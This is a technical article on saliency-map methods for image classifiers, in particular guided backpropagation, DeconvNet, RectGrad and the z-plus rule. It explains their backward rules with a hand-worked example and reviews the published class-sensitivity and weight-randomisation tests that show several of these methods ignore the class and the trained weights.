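# Output and parameter sensitivity tests for guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and other non-negative backpropagation attributions

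## Saliency maps, backward rules and the two sensitivity principles

A saliency map is an array of scores for how important each element of a neural network's input is to one of the network's outputs. When the input is a photograph, the elements are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heat map over the picture. Many papers call the same thing an attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the input features. Saliency maps can reveal when a classifier gets the right answer for a bad reason. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, describe a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs.

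A map can only do that job if it depends on the network. DeconvNet (2013) and guided backpropagation (2014) produce unusually sharp maps. Both discard negative values as they pass a signal from the network's output back to its input, and several later methods do something similar. All of these methods are suspected of showing whatever stands out in the image, regardless of which class is being explained and almost regardless of the network's weights.

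### The classifier and its gradient map

The networks are mostly convolutional image classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A hidden unit $j$ computes its pre-activation $z_j = \sum_i w_{ij} a_i + b_j$ from the activations $a_i$ of the layer below, and outputs $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$. The unit is active when $z_j$ is positive. The last layer outputs a raw score for each class, called its logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

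Explanations normally start from a class's logit because its probability can be raised simply by lowering the scores of other classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason when generating images to maximise a class's score.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* defines its saliency map using the gradient of a class logit with respect to the image's pixels. The paper starts with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where the magnitude of a weight measures how much its pixel matters to class $c$. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the entries of this gradient. A single backward pass computes them all. The map shows the magnitude of each entry, or for a colour image the largest magnitude among the three channels. A small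 change to a pixel with a high score changes the logit a lot.

These maps contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, with a network trained only on image labels. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. But the maps looked speckled, and people found them hard to read.

Visual noise in a saliency map is not necessarily a fault if the goal is faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the network computed rather than what looks plausible to a person. A faithful map of a noisy computation may well be noisy. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, point out that a ground truth would require full knowledge of how the model reaches its decision, which is what the map is meant to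 provide. Agreement among methods offers little help either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. These difficulties explain the interest in minimum requirements, which can rule out a method even when the right answer is unknown.

### Five rules for the way back

Here $R_i$ is the signal that arrives from above at the output of hidden unit $i$, and $T_i$ is what a rule lets through the ReLU. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, $w^+ = \max(0, w)$, and $\tau$ is a threshold.

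| Rule | Step | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $T_i = \mathbf{1}(z_i > 0)\, R_i$ | signal at inactive units |
| DeconvNet | $T_i = \mathbf{1}(R_i > 0)\, R_i$ | negative signal |
| Guided backpropagation | $T_i = \mathbf{1}(z_i > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(R_i > 0)\, R_i$ | signal at inactive units, and negative signal |
| RectGrad | $T_i = \mathbf{1}(a_i R_i > \tau)\, R_i$ | signal whose product with the activation does not exceed $\tau$ |
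| z-plus | $R_i = \sum_j \dfrac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}\, R_j$ | negative contributions to each unit |

In the gradient, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad, unit $i$ receives the signal $\sum_j w_{ij} T_j$ from the linear layer above, with the signs of the weights kept. These methods differ only at the ReLU, whereas the z-plus rule changes the linear step.

The condition $z_i > 0$ is the forward mask, and $R_i > 0$ is the backward ReLU. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that ordinary backpropagation masks according to the activations below, and hence the image, while DeconvNet masks according to the signal above. Guided backpropagation applies both masks. Without ReLUs, the gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation would all give the same map. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors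 of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) observes that the linear approximation that justifies the gradient map therefore cannot explain why the other two look so much better.

DeconvNet was originally meant to show which input pattern had activated a given feature in the middle of a network, not to explain class decisions. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) set every other activation in that feature's layer to zero and sent the remaining one down through three operations per layer. Unpooling returns each value to the position where the forward pass found the largest value in a small window; these recorded positions are called switches. Rectification sets negative values to zero. Filtering applies the learned filters in transposed form. Zeiler and Fergus rectified because feature maps in a ReLU network are never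 negative, so a valid reconstruction of one should not be negative either. This argument concerns reconstruction and has no bearing on whether negative signal matters to a class.

Zeiler and Fergus successfully used DeconvNet to diagnose problems in the leading ImageNet network of the day. They saw that its first layers covered middle frequencies poorly and suffered from aliasing, and they improved accuracy by making the filters and the stride smaller. They also slid a grey square over test images and found that a feature's activity dropped when the square hid the region in its visualisation. But the same experiment showed that the strongest feature can respond to a different part of the image from the one the classification depends on most. In one photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the text on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most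 on the wheel.

Guided backpropagation was developed to address a practical problem with DeconvNet. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network with no max-pooling, and therefore no switches, and DeconvNet produced no recognisable structure from its higher layers. They argued that higher layers respond to many variants of a pattern, so a reconstruction must depend on the particular image. Guided backpropagation adds this dependence through the forward ReLU mask. It also keeps DeconvNet's backward ReLU, which blocks negative gradients, the ones belonging to neurons that lower the activation of the unit being visualised. When they added max-pooling to the trained network to give DeconvNet its switches, guided backpropagation still produced cleaner pictures, as it did in a control network trained with max-pooling from the start. They note in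 a figure caption that neither method computes a true gradient, only "an imputed version".

RectGrad generalises both. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) attributes the noise in gradient maps to irrelevant features that activate ReLUs and so let the gradient through. RectGrad multiplies each unit's activation by the signal that reaches it, and passes the signal on only where this product exceeds a threshold $\tau$, set at a chosen percentile of the products in each layer. It then multiplies the final signal by the input and drops negative values. With $\tau = 0$, the result equals guided backpropagation times the input, again with negative values dropped. The maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, which the paper attributes to most activations being zero, keeping $\tau$ near zero. Only higher percentiles gave sparser maps, and most of the paper's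 comparisons used the 98th.

Their evidence may not show that the noise is a fault. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels, trained a network, and found that gradient maps still gave the corner non-zero scores. Because the corner was useless for the task, they concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful. But a non-zero derivative in the corner means that the logit does respond to small changes there. The network may have learned to do the task without the corner and still respond to it, in which case the map describes the network correctly.

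The final multiplication by the input also introduces a colour bias, according to *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020). ImageNet preprocessing centres pixel values on zero, so a pixel of mid-range colour gets a low score whatever its role. The paper proposes omitting the multiplication.

The z-plus rule has a different origin. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) divide the output value itself among the pixels, so that the scores add up to it. They derive the shares by applying a Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time. For a neuron with relevance $R_j = \max(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j)$, non-negative inputs and a bias of zero or less, they find a nearby point where $R_j$ is zero by shrinking only the inputs that have positive weights. Each of these inputs changes in proportion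 to $a_i$, so its term in the expansion is proportional to $a_i w_{ij}^+$. Since the terms must sum to $R_j$, this gives the rule in the table. Inputs with negative weights receive no relevance because they are left unchanged.

Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that a map with no negative scores assumes that the model contains no contradictory evidence. Their framework also assumes that the output is zero when the object is absent and positive when it is present, which suits a detector better than it suits logits, which can be negative.

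*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) lists Excitation Backprop and LRP-alpha1-beta0, a setting of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), as equivalents of this rule. It also describes the rule as the limit of LRP-gamma as $\gamma \to \infty$. LRP-gamma replaces $w$ by $w + \gamma w^+$ in both numerator and denominator, so it treats positive and negative weights alike at $\gamma = 0$ and favors positive weights more as $\gamma$ grows, with only positive weights counting in the limit.

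### Why the clean pictures spread, and early doubts

People preferred these maps because they show recognizable features. A gradient map of a cat shows scattered speckles that a reader has to take on trust, while a guided map shows eyes, whiskers and the outline of the ears. A reader who would identify a cat by its eyes and whiskers readily concludes that the network does too. Springenberg and colleagues cited "sharper visualizations" as the method's advantage, and Nie and colleagues report that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet drew much attention both in deep learning and in other fields. Researchers first used these methods to visualize features, then used them unchanged to explain decisions. Kindermans and colleagues still classify DeconvNet and guided backpropagation as "signal methods", which isolate the input patterns that stimulate higher neurons, and reserve the word attribution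 for methods that divide up an output value. Montavon and colleagues had already noted in 2015 that DeconvNet gives its pixel values no defined meaning beyond forming a pattern that people can interpret.

Nie and colleagues credit Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), Selvaraju and colleagues (2016) and Samek and colleagues (2017) with observing that gradient maps change strongly with the class label, while guided backpropagation and DeconvNet give cleaner maps that stay almost the same. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in their own experiments and added a theory in which the two methods largely recover the input image. Even a network small enough to compute by hand shows one way a map can lose its dependence on the class.

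### Three hidden units by hand

An example network has two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and no biases. The hidden units have the weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-3)$, and the input is $(2,1)$. The pre-activations are 2, 1 and $-1$, so the third unit is inactive and the activations are $(2,1,0)$. Class A has output weights $(1,-3,1)$, so its logit is $2 - 3 = -1$. Class B has output weights $(3,-1,-1)$ and a logit of $6 - 1 = 5$, so the network predicts B.

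| Rule | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1,-3)$ | $(3,-1)$ |
| DeconvNet | $(2,-3)$ | $(3,0)$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $(1,0)$ | $(3,0)$ |
| RectGrad, $\tau = 0$ | $(2,0)$ | $(6,0)$ |
| z-plus, starting from a relevance of 1 | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |

The gradient maps for A and B differ. Their cosine is $6/10 = 0.6$, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. It is still 0.6 if one takes magnitudes, as Simonyan and colleagues do. The signed maps show that the second input counts heavily against A, whose logit it lowers from 2 to $-1$, and only mildly against B.

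Guided backpropagation gives $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ for the two classes. These look identical as heat maps, because heat maps rescale their values to a fixed colour range. The second input could appear only through the second hidden unit, but both classes give that unit a negative weight, so the backward ReLU sets its signal to zero. RectGrad and z-plus lose the second input in the same way.

DeconvNet distinguishes the classes here only because it lacks the forward mask, so the inactive third unit contributes its weights $(1,-3)$ to the map for A. Removing that unit changes no logit for this input, yet the two DeconvNet maps become $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, the same as the guided ones.

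Changing the weights has equally little effect on the guided map. When B's output weights change to $(5,-2,4)$, the logit rises to 8 and the gradient becomes $(5,-2)$, but the guided map becomes $(5,0)$, which is the same as the old map after scaling.

Output weights of $(-1,2,0)$, however, would change the guided map to $(0,2)$, because only the second unit would then have a positive weight. With one hidden layer, the guided map is the sum of the incoming weight vectors of all active units with positive output weights, each multiplied by its unit's output weight. Two classes get different maps whenever these sums point in different directions. The example therefore shows how negative evidence gets lost, but not that guided backpropagation fails in every case. Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks behave like A and B.

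### Two senses of "non-negative"

The term "non-negative backpropagation" covers two different operations. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet rectify the signal and then multiply it by the ordinary signed weights, which can make values negative again, as in the $-3$ of DeconvNet's map for A. The next ReLU in the backward pass removes these negative values, but no ReLU follows the last step into the pixels, so a finished guided map may contain negative scores. Each layer's effect on the signal also depends on the signal's signs, so no fixed matrix describes the backward pass for all classes. RectGrad works the same way, with a stricter filter and a final threshold at zero.

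For a given input, the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with entries $a_i w_{ij}^+ / \sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+$. These entries are all non-negative, and the shares from any one unit sum to 1. The whole backward pass is a product of such matrices, and this product is the same for every class. Long products of non-negative matrices tend towards rank 1, and when a matrix has rank 1, the starting relevance affects only the scale of the result. This argument does not apply directly to guided backpropagation, whose weights keep their signs, so the insensitivity shared by the two groups of methods may have separate causes.

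### What the two principles demand

Let $\phi(x, \theta, c)$ be the map that a method produces for input $x$, network weights $\theta$ and class $c$, scaled to a common range.

Output sensitivity, which many papers call class sensitivity, requires $\phi(x,\theta,c)$ and $\phi(x,\theta,c')$ to differ if the logits of classes $c$ and $c'$ depend on the input in different ways. The image $x$ and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

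For a fixed image $x$ and class $c$, parameter sensitivity requires the attributions $\phi(x,\theta,c)$ and $\phi(x,\theta',c)$ to differ if replacing the learned weights $\theta$ with $\theta'$ changes how the logit depends on the input.

The if-clauses in these principles matter, but people often leave them out. If one logit is exactly three times another, the two classes should have the same map up to scale. Likewise, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so the map should not change either. In practice, testers avoid the problem by replacing trained weights with random ones, which destroys what the network learned.

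A faithful attribution method must satisfy both principles. If a map is the same for every class, it must be wrong about at least one of any two logits that rely on different pixels. If a map stays the same when the trained weights are replaced, it contains nothing that came from training, so it cannot show what the trained network does with the image. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that a method that violates either principle cannot explain model behaviour. This is right for a method that fails consistently, but one pair of matching maps on one image, like the guided maps above, shows only that those two maps do not account for the difference between those two logits.

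Neither principle implies the other. A map of the average activation in a network's first layer changes with the weights but is the same for every class. A method that returned a fixed image for each class would give different maps for different classes, whatever the weights.

A method can satisfy both sensitivity principles without being faithful. In the worked example, swapping the gradient map's two scores gives $(-3,1)$ for A and $(-1,3)$ for B, with the same cosine of 0.6. The swapped map responds to every change of class or weights exactly as the gradient does, but it gives each input the other's score. Montavon and colleagues present similar examples for their own formal requirements, that scores are never negative and that they sum to the output. A map that spreads the output evenly over all pixels meets both requirements, and so does one that assigns it all to the first pixel. Before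 scaling, these uninformative maps even change with the class because the output value changes, so the comparison has to use scaled maps. Khakzar and colleagues find that, in practice, some methods give different maps for different classes, yet on many images the maps still do not pick out the class in question.

A faithful map should also stay the same when the network's computation stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues call one version of this requirement input invariance. They add a constant vector $m$ to every input of a network and change the first-layer biases from $b$ to $b - w^T m$. The bias change cancels the shift, so all activations and outputs match those of the original network. On handwritten digits, the gradient and guided backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two networks. The gradient multiplied by the input did not, because the input includes the shift.

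## Testing whether a map responds to the class it explains

To test output sensitivity, a tester keeps the image and the weights fixed, computes the maps for two classes and measures how much they differ. The tester must choose the images, the two classes, a way of scaling the maps, a measure of difference and a reference method. A bad choice of any of these can make an insensitive method look sensitive, or the reverse.

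### Choosing the images

The test is clearest on images that show objects of two classes the network knows. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) used a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. They explained the class "elephant" for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, using Excitation Backprop, which applies the z-plus rule. The map visibly failed to suppress the zebra.

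If the elephant had been alone in the image, the same method would have highlighted it and the map would have looked right. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) suggest that the failure went unnoticed for so long partly because the usual test datasets, MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, have only one class of object per image. They add that when a map looks odd, it is easy to blame the network.

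A tester can still use single-object images by also computing the map for a class that is absent. Most of the large experiments do this, because ImageNet offers many images and a thousand classes. However, it is unclear what the map for the absent class should show. A photograph of a cat contains no fire engine, yet the fire-engine logit still depends on the pixels in some way. If the image contains objects from both classes, there is an object for each map to highlight.

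### Choosing the two classes

The easiest test compares the maps for two random logits on each image. Two random ImageNet classes seldom have much in common, so a faithful method should usually give them different maps. But both classes are normally absent from the image, and few users want to know how a network arrived at low scores for them. Pairing the true class with a random one partly avoids this problem, because one of the two maps is then one a user would look at.

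*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) instead pairs the highest-scoring class with the lowest-scoring one. This gives the widest gap between the two scores, and because the choice isn't random, another tester with the same network and images will get the same pairs.

The two highest-scoring classes are a poor pair to compare. In ImageNet they are often closely related, such as "tabby" and "tiger cat", and a network may rightly use the same fur and ears for both. A faithful method would then give two similar maps and fail the test.

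Classes with unrelated names can also share evidence. Zhang and colleagues also applied a classifier with about 18,000 tags to a family photograph, and its map for "father" lies mostly on the child. They suggest that the classifier's output for "father" may depend strongly on a child being present. If so, "father" and "boy" should have similar maps in this photograph. Testers therefore average over hundreds or thousands of images.

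Some methods also need a positive logit to start from. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) allowed for this in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* when they tested layer-wise relevance propagation with the z-plus rule in all layers above the first. For each image, they computed one map for each of the three top predictions and a fourth for ten random classes, which they drew from the top hundred so that the score passed back would be positive. The four maps were almost identical on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet.

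### Scaling the maps

The three-unit network above shows why the maps need scaling. Guided backpropagation gave $(1,0)$ for class A and $(3,0)$ for class B, a Euclidean distance of 2. The gradient maps, $(1,-3)$ and $(3,-1)$, are 2.83 apart, so guided backpropagation looks only a little less sensitive than the gradient. When each map is divided by its length, the distance is 0 for guided backpropagation and 0.89 for the gradient.

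Scaling removes a difference in magnitude that a viewer of heat maps could not have seen anyway, but it hides real information from anyone who works with the raw scores. In the example, the signal through the first hidden unit is three times as strong for B as for A. If a method fails the test after scaling, its heat maps don't respond to the class, but its raw magnitudes may still carry some information about it.

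Scaled maps can also differ by an amount too small to see. For one photograph, Sixt and colleagues computed z-plus maps on VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" and scaled both to run from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference, which adds up absolute values, was 0.000371, so the maps depended slightly on the class even though they look identical side by side. Gu and colleagues use such small differences by subtracting a map for the other classes from the map for the target class and keeping only the positive values.

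A worse problem arises when one of the maps is empty. Suppose the tester starts the z-plus rule from the logit itself and sets negative logits to zero, following deep Taylor decomposition's assumption that relevance is never negative. Class A in the small network has a logit of $-1$, so its map is $(0,0)$. Class B's map is $(5,0)$, or $(1,0)$ after scaling. The distance between them is 1, larger than the gradient's 0.89, even though the z-plus rule gives A and B the same map whenever both maps are nonzero.

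Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, measured distances between the maps for two fixed classes on 1,000 ImageNet images, using VGG19. Deep Taylor decomposition had a larger average distance than guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, which suggests some sensitivity to the class, but the average was raised by images in which one class had a negative logit and an all-zero map while the other had a normal map. In the remaining images the two maps were practically the same, and Deng and colleagues concluded that the method is insensitive to the class. Choosing positive scores, as Gu and colleagues did, prevents this problem, as does starting every class from a relevance of 1. A histogram of the distances would at least have revealed the problem by showing two separate clumps.

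### Measuring the difference

Write $\hat\phi(x,\theta,c)$ for the scaled map. The simplest measure is the average $l_2$ distance over $N$ images,

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert \hat\phi(x_n,\theta,c_n)-\hat\phi(x_n,\theta,c'_n)\right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $c_n$ and $c'_n$ are the two classes chosen for image $x_n$. It compares the maps pixel by pixel. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares them patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images; it has weaknesses of its own, which matter most when the maps are sparse or noisy. Spearman's rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two orderings. It ignores any rescaling that keeps the order, so it needs no separate scaling step.

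Zhang and colleagues' pointing game differs in using labeled object locations. The tester computes a map for every class present in the image and checks whether the map's highest point falls on an object of that class. In 2020, Khakzar and colleagues proposed a restricted version, in which the tester computes only the map for the highest-scoring class and uses it for every object in the image.

| Protocol | What the tester compares | Measure | Result if the method ignores the class |
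|---|---|---|---|
| Average $l_2$ distance | Maps for two classes, usually random | Length of the pixelwise difference | 0 |
| Random-logit test | Maps for the true class and a random class | SSIM | 1 |
| Class-sensitivity metric | Maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes | Rank correlation | 1 |
| Pointing game | Each class's map with that class's objects | Share of maps whose peak hits | No fixed value |
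| Restricted pointing game | The top class's map with every object | Share of hits | Same as in the ordinary game |

### Setting the result beside a reference

The distance between real maps is rarely exactly 0 or 1, and an average distance of 0.3 can't be interpreted until another method has been tested the same way. The usual reference is the plain gradient. It suits guided backpropagation especially well because the two methods differ only in the backward ReLU. If the gradient maps for two logits differ and the guided maps do not, the logits respond differently to the pixels and the backward ReLU has removed the difference.

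Researchers disagree, however, about how sensitive the gradient itself is. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) as evidence that it is sensitive, while Gu and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that gradient maps do not discriminate between classes. Part of the disagreement may come from what people compare. Two gradient maps can have entirely different speckles over the same region of the image, so the $l_2$ distance between them is large even though they look like the same blob from a distance.

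Noise can also produce a high $l_2$ distance. Two independent noise maps with many pixels, each scaled to length 1, lie about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, so a method that returned fresh noise for every class would score very well. Running the same test on noise maps takes little effort and shows what distance a method can reach without using any information about the class.

### The experiments on whole maps

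In 2018, Nie and colleagues ran the $l_2$ test on 10,000 images from the ImageNet test set. For each image, they picked two random logits of VGG-16 and computed the distance between their maps, once with trained weights and once with random weights. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation. They interpret this as a tradeoff in which guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures but is slightly less sensitive.

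The result for the trained network is more informative because gradient maps look like noise when the weights are random. The large distance between those maps shows that they change from logit to logit, but not that a reader could learn anything from them. For guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, the small distances are informative in both networks. The logits of a random network are also different functions of the image, so a sensitive method would have to give them different maps.

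Sixt and colleagues' 2020 random-logit test covers more methods on fewer images. They used SSIM to compare the map for the true class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet validation images. On VGG-16, the methods fell into two groups. One group, which included guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad and the z-plus rule, gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1. A separate measurement in the same paper showed that these are the methods in which signals from different starting points become nearly parallel as they propagate backward. The remaining methods had SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues report the same clustering for ResNet-50, a much deeper network with skip connections.

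An SSIM of 0.8 counts as a pass here only because it is clearly separated from the other group's values. On its own it would look like a failure, since two photographs with an SSIM of 0.8 are quite alike. The gap between the groups is better evidence than either value, and it does not depend on a threshold between similar and different.

Rebuffi and colleagues' class-sensitivity metric, also from 2020, is the average correlation between the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. They computed it for VGG16 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, and repeated it for maps taken at different layers. Guided backpropagation and Excitation Backprop had correlations close to 1 at every layer. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, had the correlation closest to 0. It subtracts, for example, a map for "non-elephant" from the map for "elephant".

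Rebuffi and colleagues treat a correlation of 0 between the maps for the top class and the lowest-scoring class as ideal. They reason that the lowest-scoring class is not in the image, so its map should be uninformative and unrelated to the top class's map. But several methods had negative correlations, including the gradient summed over its channels and Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that the network has learned opposite relationships for the two classes, so evidence for one is evidence against the other.

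That explanation undermines the choice of 0 as the target correlation. Suppose the lowest logit is the negative of the highest one. Every pixel that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so a faithful signed map must change sign at every pixel, which gives a correlation of $-1$. If the map shows only magnitudes, as Simonyan and colleagues' does, the maps for the two logits are identical and the correlation is $+1$. The signed and magnitude maps both describe the network correctly. A correlation near 1 therefore doesn't prove that a method has failed if it discards signs only at the end, and a tester should compare signed maps where they exist.

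This argument does little to support guided backpropagation. On the same network and images, the summed gradient shows that the highest and lowest logits respond to the pixels in roughly opposite ways, but the guided maps rank the pixels in nearly the same order for both. Khakzar and colleagues later computed the same kind of correlation on images from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes, and got 0.99 for guided backpropagation.

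### The panda and the busby

Nie and colleagues also tested the methods with an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the network classifies it differently. They applied the fast gradient sign method to a photograph of a panda that the trained VGG-16 had classified correctly, changing every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. The network then classified the panda as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

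The map now explains a different class, and the altered pixels have also switched some of the network's ReLUs on or off. Neither change visibly affected the map. This result is more damaging for guided backpropagation because its forward mask depends on those ReLUs, so the mask changed too.

The change in the gradient map is harder to interpret. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, want an explanation to change significantly under an adversarial attack, but to stay stable when a small perturbation doesn't change the decision. The panda experiment tests only the first requirement. If random noise of the same strength altered the gradient map just as much while the network still answered "panda", the change under attack would have nothing to do with the class. A tester can separate the effect of the class from that of the perturbation by computing the map for "busby"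 on the original photograph, which changes the class without changing the state of any ReLU. This is the ordinary output-sensitivity test. The test on 10,000 images should carry more weight than the adversarial version, which uses only one image.

### Whether the map lands on the right object

A method that marked the zebra for "elephant" and the elephant for "zebra" would score very well on the whole-map measures, as the swapped gradient map above does, but it would fail the pointing game.

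Rebuffi and colleagues count a hit when a map's highest point lies on the annotated object or within 15 pixels of it, then average the accuracies of the individual classes. On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6%, because photographers tend to put their subject there. They therefore also report results for a "difficult" subset, in which objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Pointing at the centre scores only 42.4% on this subset.

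Even so, the game is only a rough test of output sensitivity. The following scores are for ResNet50, with each method evaluated at the layer where it did best.

| Method | All images | Difficult subset |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3% | 67.9% |
| Gradient | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| Excitation Backprop | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 90.7% | 82.2% |

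Guided backpropagation is within three points of the gradient in both columns, and Excitation Backprop is ahead of it. Both methods score this well even though their class correlations on VGG16 were near 1. Finding a conspicuous object is often enough for a hit. Only the contrastive variant is clearly ahead, and it gains more on the difficult images, where the choice of object matters.

Khakzar and colleagues designed the restricted game to separate sensitivity to the class from the ability to locate objects. If an image shows a dog and a cat that do not overlap, and "dog" has the highest score, a perfect method hits both animals in the ordinary game. In the restricted game it has to use the dog's map for the cat as well, so it hits only the dog. A method that always points at the dog hits one of the two animals in both games. The drop in score from the ordinary game to the restricted one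 therefore indicates sensitivity, and Khakzar and colleagues found a much smaller drop for guided backpropagation than for the gradient.

Equal scores do not prove that the maps are equal, though, because peaks at random positions would hit equally often in both games even if every class had its own map. Something like this seems to occur with Grad-CAM++, which scored 36.3% and 37.1% at one intermediate layer although its class correlation was only 0.23. The restricted game works best on methods that find objects reliably.

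Both games also assume that the network's evidence for a class lies on the object. The "father" map would miss if the annotation covered only the man. A faithful map of the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow would also miss, since its peak would be on the snow. A miss may mean that the map is wrong or that the network uses evidence outside the annotated object, and the score alone does not distinguish these cases.

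The same doubt applies to maps that change with the class but still cover the wrong object. Deng and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, produced maps for different classes that were far apart in $l_2$ distance. In a picture of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat, though, its map for the cat also highlighted the dog. They count this against the method, but the map could be correct if the dog's pixels lower the cat's logit, because a map that shows only magnitudes would highlight those pixels too. Covering the dog and recomputing the cat's logit would help show whether the dog's pixels have this effect.

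## Testing whether a map responds to the network's weights

A parameter sensitivity test replaces the network's weights while keeping the image and the class fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version that most later papers follow. In its simplest example, a linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so any change in the weights appears directly in the map.

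### Randomising from the top down

In cascading randomisation, the tester first replaces the weights of the last layer, which computes the logits, and recomputes the map. The tester then replaces the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights are left. Let $\theta_m^{(k)}$ be the weights when the top $k$ layers are random, with $m$ numbering the random draws. For $N$ images and $M$ draws, the test gives a curve

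$$s_k = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\hat\phi(x_n,\theta,c_n),\ \hat\phi(x_n,\theta_m^{(k)},c_n)\right),$$

where sim is a similarity measure such as SSIM or a rank correlation. For a sensitive method, the curve should fall soon after the first step. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time and left all the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on each layer separately.

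The first step of the cascade overlaps with the output-sensitivity test. In the gradient, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, the signal for class $c$ starts as the vector of output weights for that class. Choosing another class replaces this vector with another learned one, and randomising the last layer replaces it with a random one. Neither change affects anything below the last layer, including the activations and the forward masks. A method that gives the same map for every logit will therefore probably give the same map after the first step too, so the two results are not independent evidence against it, and the cascade tests something new only from the second step on.

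### The 2018 networks and verdicts

Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 93.9% top-5 accuracy, randomising it in 17 blocks. They also tested a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, whose layers are all dense (every unit connects to every unit in the layer below). They trained both small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's small pictures of clothing.

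They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, once on the signed maps and once on the magnitudes. For ImageNet they also used SSIM and compared histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the direction of edges in each part of a picture. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random Gaussian noise, and the average for each of the four measures was within 0.002 of zero.

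| Method | Weights randomised | Labels permuted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up | Pass |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change at once, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline remains | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some visible change, but the map still looks plausible | Fail |
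| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Not described separately | Fail |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the image and the baseline.

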